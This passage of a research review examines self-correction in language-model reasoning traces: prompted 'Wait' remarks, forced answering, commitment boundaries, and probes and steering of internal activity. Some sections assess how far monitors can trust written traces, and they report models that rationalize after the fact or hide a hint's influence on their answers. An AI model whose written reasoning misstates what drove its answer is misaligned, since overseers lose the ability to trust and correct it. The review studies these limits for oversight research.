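The paper's headline result is the smallest model's gain of 8.41 points. But the remark led that model to correct its wrong answers and spoil its right ones at the same rate, and accuracy rose because about twice as many of its answers were wrong initially. At the same two rates, a model that started above 50% would have lost accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B did better than that, while Llama lost 4.19 points. Gemini 1.5 Flash similarly lost accuracy when Kumar and colleagues asked it to look for errors. The paper had no control in which the models wrote a second attempt without the remark, so some of the gains may come from the extra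 computation.

The remark seemed to help most when the model had been unsure. The gain was 15.4 points for the 20% of the smallest model's math responses with the most spread-out token probabilities, and 5.8 points for the rest. The link with uncertainty almost disappeared in the full data when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem and the first answer, but it was strong in a smaller test on the final copy of the model.

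Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, held the error itself constant in order to measure the self-correction blind spot. The same wrong statement appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, and the model then continued. Success in the first case shows that the model has the knowledge to correct the error, so Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own response}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

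A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. This figure is a relative gap on errors that Tsui placed in the text, not the share of their own errors that models miss. When errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected appeared in a user's message, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, so they could have caught at least that share.

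Adding "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, almost the same as DeepSeek-R1's 90.8%. So the word can lead these models to really change their answers. But every test case contained an error, as in Kim and colleagues' test of a similar phrase, so the result doesn't measure false alarms. Prompting models after both right and wrong answers has had mixed results, which suggests that false alarms can be harmful.

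Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the typical response contained no words such as "wait" or "however", while the typical response contained 30 in one set of reasoning traces and 170 in another. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 5,306 reasoning traces, nearly all of them outside mathematics, reduced its blind spot on the three tests by 76.0%. Most reasoning models had little or no blind spot, though an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces had a 49% blind spot on trivial questions. Tsui also prompted corrections by altering a model's internal activity, which apparently works through a different mechanism from adding "Wait".

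### Before and after the first answer

Reasoning models can correct themselves without being prompted, but they seldom do so after reaching an answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics tests. A language model located every point where a trace reached a possible final answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of these points. Over 90% of the passages between one answer and the next only confirmed the earlier answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

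The 2% is a share of all such passages, including many that followed a right answer and had nothing to fix. For small models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned themselves, a wrong answer led directly to a right one about 4% to 6% of the time. This rate did not improve when they raised the share of training traces containing a successful correction from none to all.

Training on traces with more reflection raised accuracy mainly by improving the first answer. Kang and colleagues cut training traces after each answer from the first to the sixth, keeping the total number of tokens the same for every version. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, and 3.75 of those points came from better first answers. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models, raising first-answer accuracy by 7.7 and 4.6 points and the contribution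 of later reflection by 0.1 and 0.3.

The text after a model's first answer usually confirms that answer, but it corrects enough mistakes that removing it lowers accuracy. When software stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, the model used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, and its accuracy on the difficult 2025 AIME problems fell by 5.8 points.

The pens correction would not appear in these figures, because the model fixed 158 before it reached any total. Long and colleagues found that 85% to 95% of rechecks of intermediate results only confirmed the earlier result. They used a collection of past rechecks to predict which new ones would be useless, then inserted a short instruction to move on. This reduced token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy.

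The evidence is more favorable when a model explicitly replaces a step. Lee and colleagues found that 84% of the replacements were logically sound, compared with 64% of the original steps, and that 20% of the replacements contributed to a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. Models therefore often replaced steps that were already sound, although some of those steps may have followed correctly from an earlier mistake. These corrections usually come within a few steps of the mistake, and such local checks are about three times as frequent as checks of a final answer, which explains why *First Try Matters* found so little correction. An AI judge labeled the steps, and the comparison cannot show what answer the model would have reached without the correction.

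Remarks that express doubt can also help a monitor find errors. In the reasoning models' mathematics and science traces, 78.1% of the steps that a model commented on favorably were correct, compared with 66.2% of those it was unsure about and 45.6% of those it rejected. A monitor could use negative remarks to choose which steps to examine, but almost half of those steps would be correct. Finding an error would not show that the final answer was wrong, because only 14.4% of the erroneous steps contributed to a wrong final answer. Another 79.6% had no link to a final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning.

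### Early repairs and late bursts

The timing of reversals provides information that a count alone does not. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. They had the same model, with reasoning mode off, score every line for how strongly it retracted or reopened earlier work. They then grouped lines above a chosen score into a burst if each came within 500 words of the one before.

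Almost every trace contained at least one moderate reversal, including more than 93% of the correct ones. The first reversal typically came earlier in correct traces than in wrong ones (after about 2,000 words rather than 3,000 on the 2024 problems). The two groups differed more after that point. Correct traces contained about two bursts of two or more reversals, and wrong traces between four and five. Wrong traces had more bursts in all twelve combinations of model and test in the paper. In the last twentieth of a trace on the 2024 problems, 4% to 5% of the lines were reversals in correct traces and 21% to 25% in wrong ones.

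The greater length of wrong traces cannot alone explain this pattern, because position is measured as a share of the whole trace. Problem difficulty could still explain it, because the main comparisons pool all the problems and wrong traces come disproportionately from the hard ones. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also had no human labels to check the model's scores against.

The study tested a filter relevant to live monitoring, which checked each trace up to a certain point and discarded it if its reversals so far suggested that it would fail. After 2,000 words, the filter discarded 22% of the traces for 2024 and 27% of those for 2025, yet accuracy among the rest was 73.5% and 64.5%, practically the same as the 73.2% and 64.5% with no filter. After 5,000 words, accuracy was lower than with no filter, at 68.2% and 60.2%. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi present these early results as large gains,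 but they compare them with a rule that discards every trace longer than the limit, which at 2,000 words leaves almost only wrong answers. At 12,000 words the filter raised accuracy to 79.4% and 69.3%, but the length rule did slightly better, with 80.6% and 71.7%. The length of these traces would therefore have been at least as useful to a live monitor as their bursts of reversals.

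## Cutting reasoning short to find when the answer is fixed

Forced answering directly tests what a model would have answered without its reversals, which counting them cannot show. A researcher cuts the trace short, makes the model answer at once, and compares that answer with the one it gives after the full trace. Repeating this after every sentence shows how the answer changes over the trace. A related method, perturbation, alters part of the trace to see whether the answer changes.

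Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed both methods as tests of faithfulness in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight multiple-choice tests. In one question, 30% of an invented population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model had to find what share of the whole population has at least four. It multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. They then had another model alter one sentence of this reasoning, changing 24% to 20%, and let the first model continue. It reached 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the written numbers.

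This dependence varied widely between tests. The written reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of the eight tests, the 175-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often than the 13-billion-parameter model, probably because it could answer more of the questions without written reasoning. The traces averaged four sentences, which left little room for the reversals that later reasoning models write.

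If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut short, the written reasoning may still be an honest account of how the model reached it. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this. A comment on *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, an Alignment Forum post about the work, explains that each question had only one correct answer, so a capable model could reach it with or without the written reasoning. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a LessWrong post, adds that if a model already knows the answer and then makes a mistake in its written reasoning, its users would probably want it to ignore the mistake.

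### One trace, cut after every sentence

Scalena and colleagues use forced answering to find when a reasoning model's answer becomes fixed. They cut the trace after each sentence, then add the marker that ends the model's reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model completes the phrase, and they record the answer and its probability. The table shows this method on an invented trace for the pens problem, in which the model notices its error only after adding the loose pens.

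| Last sentence before the cut | Forced answer | Probability of that answer | Probability of 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 195 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 14 × 12 = 158. | 193 | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| 158 + 35 = 193. | 193 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Wait, 10 × 12 is 120 and 4 × 12 is 48, so that is 168. | 203 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 168 + 35 = 203. | 203 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Let me check: 15 × 12 − 12 is also 168. | 203 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
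| So the total is 203. | 203 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Let $p_i$ be the probability of the final answer after sentence $i$. Scalena and colleagues define the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest single rise:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(p_i - p_{i-1})$$

In this example, the answer becomes fixed at the "Wait" sentence, where the probability of 203 rises from 0.02 to 0.90. The reversal changed the answer, but the later check did not.

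The paper defines $p_i$ inconsistently. In the main text, it is the model's confidence in whatever answer it gives at that point, but in an appendix it is the probability of the final answer's first token. In the invented trace, the first definition would put the boundary at "14 × 12 = 158", where the model becomes confident of a wrong answer. Only the second finds the sentence that produced the final answer. But the paper also counts confident wrong guesses along the way, such as 193 here, which requires the first definition.

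### Where the boundary falls

Scalena and colleagues tested three open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They used MATH-500, the 2025 AIME, the ZebraLogic logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

Confidence usually rose abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came after 13% to 23% of the trace in the Google model, depending on the test, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b. After that point, confidence never fell below the midpoint between its starting and final values. Scalena and colleagues call the remaining text epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

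Before the boundary, the models often formed a confident guess and then dropped it. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, these guesses had an average probability of 0.69. Traces that contained one averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those that went straight to the final answer. This is evidence that models sometimes change their answers as they write.

A sentence's wording does not show whether it comes before or after the boundary. Sentences opened with "wait" or "but" about as often before the boundary as after it. A monitor that treats "wait" as a sign that the answer is still open would therefore often be wrong, most of all with the Google model, which wrote more than three quarters of its trace after the boundary.

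### Altering numbers before and after the boundary

Scalena and colleagues then tested whether the text on each side of the boundary mattered. They changed a random share of the numbers by 1 to 5 in either direction and forced an answer. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model still gave its original answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after. With half the numbers changed, it did so in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively.

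This test covered only gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME, and its two conditions also differed in how much of the trace they kept. When Scalena and colleagues altered numbers before the boundary, they removed everything after it, including any clean restatement of the result. When they altered the later numbers, they kept the whole trace, including the undamaged derivation. In the pens example, the first condition might leave the model with only a derivation ending in 171, while the second would leave it with the correct 168 above a garbled check. Part of the gap between 61% and 95% may therefore reflect how much undamaged text remained.

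The later text also had some influence, since altering half its numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. A better test of late checks would be to introduce errors into the early reasoning, let the model continue, and measure how often it detects and corrects them. Lanham and colleagues let their model continue after an inserted mistake, but it wrote only a few sentences.

### Successful checks move the boundary

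The claim that later checks rarely matter follows partly from how the boundary is defined. If the model in the pens example had kept 193 until its last sentence and only then found the error, the probability of 203 would have jumped there, and the boundary would have moved to the end of the trace. A late check that corrects the answer usually becomes the boundary, so the text after the boundary must consist mostly of checks that didn't change the answer.

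A final check can be worth keeping even if it rarely changes the answer. Suppose a model's first answer is wrong in 50 of 1,000 traces, and the check corrects half of those errors. The check changes nothing in 975 traces, but removing it from all 1,000 would lower accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, because the model can't predict which 25 traces need it. Kang and colleagues measured a benefit of about this size from the text after a model's first answer.

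Scalena and colleagues also tried stopping models near the boundary, which gives a rough measure of how much the remaining reasoning adds to accuracy. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to recognize when the final answer had formed. On MATH-500, the quickest setting skipped 39% of the trace and kept 89% of full accuracy, while a more cautious setting skipped 26% and kept 98%. On ZebraLogic, skipping only 6% of the trace lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%. Some of these losses arose because the probe sometimes stopped the model before the boundary, rather than because later checks were missing. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling the later text useless, since it might affect the model's confidence or its replies to follow-up questions.

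The choice of traces also limits the result. The study dropped traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and traces where reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. The boundary positions therefore describe problems where reasoning helped a lot. On easier problems, the answer may be settled before the trace begins. The second filter would also remove most traces that end in a wrong answer, in which a late check failed or never happened.

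*The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) looks at those failures in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The paper scored the answer options at the start of the trace and after each quarter. In 33.8% of the wrong answers, the wrong option already ranked first by the midpoint and stayed first. These cases are more worrying for an overseer because the second half of the trace reads as further reasoning but never corrects the mistake.

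### Partial results and brief flips

A forced answer can differ from the one the model would give if it finished reasoning. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) forced answers from versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 100 addition problems. Two versions got 99% and 98% right with no reasoning. When Dalton cut the reasoning two thirds of the way through, accuracy fell to between 17% and 22%. With the complete reasoning, it recovered to between 89% and 96%.

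A model cut off in the middle of a calculation can give whatever number it is working on, such as the sum of one column, instead of the final answer. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) found recognizable intermediate results in 30% of the failures it examined, and models often reached the right answer from the same point if allowed to continue normally. The way the researcher asks for the answer also matters. According to *OS-Pruner* (2026), some models that are cut off very early continue reasoning in the space meant for the answer.

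Some of the confident wrong guesses that Scalena and colleagues counted may therefore be partial results. One of their examples is 21, which the Google model produced on the way to 21 + 56 − 7 = 70. They also found that different traces of the same problem often share wrong guesses. Partial results would produce that pattern too, because different solutions often compute the same intermediate quantities. On multiple-choice questions the model has to name an option, so a wrong guess is more likely to be a real candidate for the final answer.

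These distortions affect some definitions of commitment more than others. Suppose that in the pens trace, the forced answer at the cut after the check were 168 instead of 203. A definition based on the largest rise would still place commitment at "Wait". *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) uses the earliest cut with a correct forced answer, and that point would not move either. But Dalton also requires every later forced answer to be correct, so the model would not commit until the last sentence. Dalton accordingly finds that commitment comes late, even in models that could do most of the sums from the start.

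In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treated the answer as fixed after its last change. They found about three brief changes of answer per trace on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so they counted only changes that lasted several sentences. This reduced the average number of changes in Qwen3-4B's mathematics traces from 7.15 to 1.64.

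The headline result, that Qwen3-4B's answer changed in only 32% of queries, is an average over very different tasks. After brief flips are removed, the answer changed at least once in 76.5% of mathematics problems, 33% of multiple-choice questions and 1.2% of cases where the model had to choose a software tool. The claim that models decide early is therefore much stronger for tool choice than for mathematics. Even in mathematics, about half of the reasoning came after the final lasting change. Using a probe to stop the model early saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

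Researchers can avoid forcing an answer by cutting the trace and letting the model finish from that point many times. If the success rate jumps after a certain sentence, that sentence looks like a turning point. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) adds a control that earlier studies lacked, in which the model starts the same problem afresh with the same total number of tokens. With this control, most of the apparent turning points were effects of the token budget.

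### Commitment measured inside the network

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measure commitment without stopping the model. They use the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate activity into probabilities for the next token. After each step of a trace, they record whether the correct answer's probability is above 0.3 and whether that answer has appeared in the text so far. Across nine open models and seven tests, the two indicators agreed on 61.9% of steps. Agreement ranged from 4.4%, for one model on a planning test called ProsQA, to 91.6%.

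The study sorts the mismatches into five overlapping types and labels 58.0% of them "confabulated". In these steps, the indicators disagree and the probability of the correct answer changes by less than 0.02. Li, Yang and colleagues interpret them as text written after the model had settled on an answer. They support this by reporting that in 314 traces the model's answer never changed during such a step. But a step counts as confabulated only if the probability hardly changes, so this result follows largely from the definition, much as with the commitment boundary.

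The label also covers the opposite case, where the correct answer has appeared in the text but the model still gives it a low probability. A trace that goes through the options of a multiple-choice question may mention the right one long before the model prefers it. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, the answer tended to appear in the text before the model preferred it. About 85% of all the "confabulated" steps were in traces where the model had not committed to its answer two or more steps before stating it. The 58.0% therefore does not measure how much reasoning follows an early decision.

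Because the measure tracks the correct answer, it also misses when the model has firmly settled on a wrong one. It may also register the correct answer only when the model is about to write it. In one trace, the model derives that a product is at least 16, but the measured probability of 16 is still zero. The probability reaches 1 at the next step, where the model writes that the minimum is 16. Li, Yang and colleagues accept that the method may be detecting the answer token here rather than knowledge of the solution.

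Two interventions give better evidence. In the first, the researchers replaced the text of a "confabulated" step with text from an unrelated trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect, while replacing another step in the same trace lowered it by about 2 points. The "confabulated" steps do seem to matter less than others, although no single step mattered much.

In the second, they cut the trace at a "confabulated" step and forced an answer. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, but only 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. They had also chosen the step where the correct answer was most probable, which biases the comparison in its favor. The advantage over nearby cuts was 8.0 points on a test of logical ordering and close to zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. Scalena and colleagues found long stretches of inert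 text on both of those tests. Li, Yang and colleagues suggest that on such problems the model may still be computing during steps that look flat.

The two studies also reach different conclusions about what determines early commitment. Scalena and colleagues found that the model mattered most. Li, Yang and colleagues found large differences between tests but no significant difference between their four main models. *Reasoning Theater* (2026), which also uses forced answering, points to task difficulty. The measures differ enough that all three findings could be correct for their own data.

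Li, Yang and colleagues also report that the trace is least reliable about timing where reasoning helps accuracy most, with a correlation of −0.42. This would be a problem for oversight, but the result depends on one test, ProsQA, without which the correlation is +0.09.

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence on whether late checks affect the answer. On 40 questions per test, the researchers added "Wait, let me verify each step" after a model had finished its reasoning and let it write a correction. Qwen 3.5 9B's score on the logical ordering test rose from 27.5% to 77.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B's on GPQA-Diamond rose from 0% to 40%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the zero suggests that Llama had often failed to give a usable answer, and some of its gain may come from fixing that. On a formal logic test, however, the extra check lowered Llama's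 score from 87.5% to 65%.

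## Reading and altering a model's internal activity during a reversal

Forced answers can be partial results. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the network's internal activity while it writes normally. They can also alter that activity and see how the text changes, which tests more directly whether a reversal affects what the model writes next.

### Probes, steering and ablation

As a transformer processes a token, each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Call this list $h$. Suppose a researcher records $h$ at the end of many sentences like "14 × 12 = 158", some of which come just before a reversal. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

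$$w = \bar h_{\text{reversal}} - \bar h_{\text{no reversal}}$$

The simplest kind of probe scores a new sentence by how closely its $h$ aligns with $w$. If the scores predict reversals in new traces, the activity contains information about upcoming reversals. But the model may not use that information. The probe could have detected the difficulty of the problem, which correlates with reversals.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activity, and ablation removes whatever part of the activity lies along it:

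$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha w \qquad\qquad h_{\text{ablated}} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

If steering produces more reversals, the direction can cause them. Any large enough push will disrupt a network, so a careful experiment also includes pushes of the same size in random directions. Even then, steering can't prove that the model ordinarily relies on the direction, because it may move the activity to values that never occur normally. Ablation, which removes the direction, is a better test. If reversals become rarer and the rest of the writing is unharmed, the model was probably using the direction. If reversals persist, the model may have another way to produce them.

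### When the coming answer becomes readable

*Reasoning Theater* compares three ways to predict a model's final answer from the first part of its trace: a probe, forced answering and a monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text and may decline to guess. The researchers tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while the science questions in GPQA-Diamond take several steps of reasoning.

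A probe that read the activity at a single token predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers to recall questions only 32% of the time. A probe that weighed the activity at every token so far reached 88%. The same kind of probe reached only 28% after training on random labels, so the 88% probe was reading the answer from the model's activity rather than solving the questions itself.

On recall questions, the probe could predict the eventual answer with high accuracy from the start of the trace, well before the monitor could. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together. The researchers compared how steeply the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose over the trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes differed by 0.417 on recall and by 0.012 on science. The contrast between recall and science was weaker for GPT-OSS, whose slopes differed by 0.435 and 0.227.

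These figures measure how the probe's lead in accuracy over the monitor changes, not how large it is. A probe that stayed ahead by a constant margin would score zero, so 0.012 doesn't mean the text revealed as much as the activity did. The monitor was also instructed to decline rather than guess too early, which probably widened the gap at the start of the recall traces.

On a recall question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with over 90% confidence from the first step. Yet the model wrote in its trace that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. This is a clear case of early commitment. On a question about the programming language Python, by contrast, the probe first predicted an option based on the rules of Python 2. At step 38, the model began discussing how Python 3 differs, and the probe's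 prediction changed to another option at about the same point.

The probe was accurate enough to be used to stop reasoning early. On recall questions, stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 80% of the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On the science questions, the main text reports a 40% saving with the same share of accuracy kept, while the abstract reports 30%.

### Whether reversals go with doubt

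The researchers also checked whether reversals appear in traces where the answer already seems settled. They counted a trace as confident if the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout. Gemini then labeled the steps where the model explicitly corrected itself, questioned earlier reasoning or had a sudden realization. The table gives the number of these events per step on recall questions.

| Model and event | Confident traces | Other traces |
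|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, questioning earlier reasoning | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek-R1, realization | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-R1, explicit correction | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all events | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS, all events | 0.053 | 0.096 |

DeepSeek-R1 produced these events less than half as often in confident traces, which is good evidence that reversals go with doubt. But the table does not support the claim in the abstract of *Reasoning Theater* that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. DeepSeek-R1 was confident in 215 of 522 traces, so about a quarter of the events would fall in confident traces if all traces had the same number of steps. The overall rate of 0.038 events per step implies that the confident traces were shorter, but even then their share is about 15%.

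The other traces did not necessarily contain large shifts either, since a trace in which the probe stayed at 80% throughout would be among them. Question difficulty alone could also produce much of the pattern, because on an easy question the probe's confidence is high and the model has little to reconsider.

A stricter test is whether reversals coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. The researchers looked for jumps of 20 points in the leading option's probability from one step to the next, then checked for a reversal within ten steps. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to question its reasoning after a jump as in stretches without one, but there was no such link on science questions. GPT-OSS did so after 59% of jumps on recall questions, compared with 35% of other stretches, but on science questions it did so less often after a jump. In some settings, the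 reversal tended to come before the jump. The results also depended on the size of the jump and the number of steps, and the researchers concluded that there was no simple pattern. A monitor therefore cannot assume that the model's answer changed where "wait" appears.

### Answers settled before the trace begins

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for signs that a model had committed to an answer before writing anything. They gave yes-or-no questions to five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, ended each prompt with "Let's think step by step:", and probed the model's internal activity at the colon.

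Each probe's score is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The probes scored at least 0.98 on questions about anachronisms and social norms, and 0.81 to 0.96 on whether a statement about sports was plausible. They scored only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where writing out the reasoning generally improved accuracy most. The model apparently arrived at its answers to those questions largely while writing out the reasoning.

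Cox and colleagues then steered the models along the probe's direction as the models wrote. This often flipped the answer, and did so more reliably than random pushes of the same size. In some steered traces, the model changed the facts to fit the new answer. One model correctly judged a sentence about the soccer player Lionel Messi, but after steering, it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and reached the opposite conclusion. In other traces, the model kept the facts but contradicted them in its answer. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then called that statement implausible.

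These traces show what rationalization can look like when the researchers know what influenced the answer. But the steering continued through the final answer, so it may have directly made the word "yes" or "no" more likely instead of changing the model's earlier commitment to an answer.

Answers that existed before the trace could also change depending on what the trace contained. When Cox and colleagues replaced the trace with an ellipsis, the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers replaced it with an argument for the wrong answer, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms.

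These results probably do not carry over to reasoning models. In GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model in the paper, the probe was much less accurate on every task except anachronisms. Steering along the probe's direction barely changed the answers, even on anachronisms, where the probe still scored above 0.9 at predicting them. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes the final answer depend more on the written tokens.

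*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on one question. The user wants to wash a car, the car wash is 100 meters away, and the model must say whether to walk or drive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. Qwen3-8B made the same mistake in 194 of 210 responses, and reasoning at length helped only slightly.

Jo read the model's activity with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another network's internal states. Just before the first recommendation, the oracle reported "walk" in 15 of 22 responses (68%), compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text. It even reported "walk" in five of the six responses that went on to recommend driving.

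Jo suggests that walking was the model's default and that reasoning occasionally overrode it late. If so, those six responses contain real changes of answer. But the oracle's output was "walk" at least as often before a "drive" recommendation as before a "walk" recommendation, so it did not predict the outcome. It may reflect only that the question was about a very short trip. The oracle's output also depended on how Jo worded the question. When the activity included the recommendation, the oracle gave the model's answer in 2 of 16 cases if the question was open and in 11 of 16 if it offered "walk" and "drive" as options.

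### Detecting rationalization from activity

In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used hints to create cases where something outside the written reasoning changed a model's answer. They asked three models (4 to 8 billion parameters) multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favored option A. They labeled a response "motivated" if the model chose the hinted option only when the hint was present, and "aligned" if it chose that option either way. They excluded reasoning traces that mentioned the hint.

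A probe applied before the model began writing predicted which responses would be motivated, with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned responses, it did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small monitor that read the whole trace. A probe applied at the end of the trace did better than the monitor, though by less for the Llama model.

This shows that the model's internal activity contains information the monitor missed. A monitor might still be able to find that information in the text if it had the same training as the probe, which was trained on many labeled examples of the task. GPT-5 nano had only a description of how the hint worked.

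Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could identify which option the hint had favored. In one set of Qwen3-8B traces, accuracy was 99% at the start, fell close to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The hint may instead have been available throughout but not stored at the middle tokens. Their probe read one token at a time, and in *Reasoning Theater*, a single-token probe missed answers that were readable from the whole trace.

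### What happens just before a reversal

Some probes can predict a reversal before the model writes it. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* reports that 3% to 10% of the chunks in reasoning traces revised an earlier step, and that these revisions came in clusters. Probes were better than features of the text at predicting whether backtracking would begin in the next chunk. At best, the probes caught 47% of these cases while wrongly flagging 5% of the other chunks. If backtracking began in one chunk in twenty, about a third of the flags would be correct.

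Low confidence can trigger a reversal. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues studied the moment when a model has proposed an answer and could stop (*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, 2026). In three 32-billion-parameter models, about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, but the models proposed that answer five to nine times on average.

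After each proposal, the researchers had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They averaged the model's internal activity for high ratings, subtracted the average for low ratings, and used the result as a confidence direction. Adding this direction at the end of a proposal lowered the probability that the next word would be "Wait", "But" or a similar word by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points.

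The confidence direction worked about as well as a direction computed from the difference between final proposals and those that led to more reasoning. The two directions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 would mean identical directions. The second direction had much less effect on the model's stated confidence, so the confidence direction did more than suppress the word "Wait".

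Cheng and colleagues also edited the text instead of the activity. Replacing a proposal with a more confident sentence had little effect on the chance of a reversal word, while steering a single token had a large effect. Adding a confident sentence after the proposal was the most effective way to make the model finish soon afterward. The wording of a trace can therefore influence when the model stops, even though the model's internal confidence had more effect on the next word.

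These experiments show that lowering confidence can cause a reversal, which the correlations in *Reasoning Theater* could not show. They don't show how often a drop in confidence causes reversals in normal use. In one of the three models, which DeepSeek had trained on responses from DeepSeek-R1, activity along the confidence direction did not predict whether the model would stop after a proposal. Models also sometimes stopped without sounding confident, writing that they had already spent a long time on the problem.

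*The Value Axis* (2026) looks for a broader internal signal of whether a model is on the right track. Its data show why traces with and without reversals are hard to compare. Of the 1,584 traces that contained phrases such as "Wait" or "I made a mistake", 83% were longer than 2,000 tokens, compared with 45% of the 2,966 traces without them. A comparison at token 2,000 therefore includes most of the first group but only the longest 45% of the second.

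### Taking reversals away

*Backtracking is Decorative*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tests whether reasoning models need to backtrack. The researchers found an internal signal that drives the decision to change course before the model writes "Wait". Removing the signal cut backtracking by about half without changing accuracy. The result held across several model families and on mathematical and other reasoning.

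According to Kou and colleagues, earlier research found that suppressing words such as "wait" only slightly reduced the accuracy of models trained with reinforcement learning. Cheng and colleagues steered models toward confidence after the models had proposed an answer, and kept steering as the models wrote. The models then wrote 1,323 fewer tokens and proposed about four fewer further answers, with little loss of accuracy.

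Many reversals are evidently dispensable, but some may not be. The half that survived the ablation could include most of the useful ones. Repairs and spoiled answers could also cancel out in the average. Small benefits are hard to detect. If reversals rescued 2% of answers and the ablation removed half of those rescues, accuracy would fall by one percentage point, which is within the sampling error of a 500-question test.

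Kang and colleagues lowered accuracy by stopping a model at its first answer, but this removed entire checks. An ablation that prevents the model from writing "Wait" may still let it recalculate a step in other words.

The timing of steering seems to matter too. When Cheng and colleagues applied weak steering toward confidence from the first token, average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points across the three models. On the 2026 AIME, Olmo 3 32B's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 75.8%, but only to 79.2% when steering began after the first 5,000 tokens. This suggests that reconsidering early, while the model is still choosing an approach, is more useful than rechecking a finished answer. But the evidence is thin, because the drop for Olmo appears to be six traces out of 120, and delaying the steering made the result worse in the DeepSeek-trained model.

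### The parts of the mechanism

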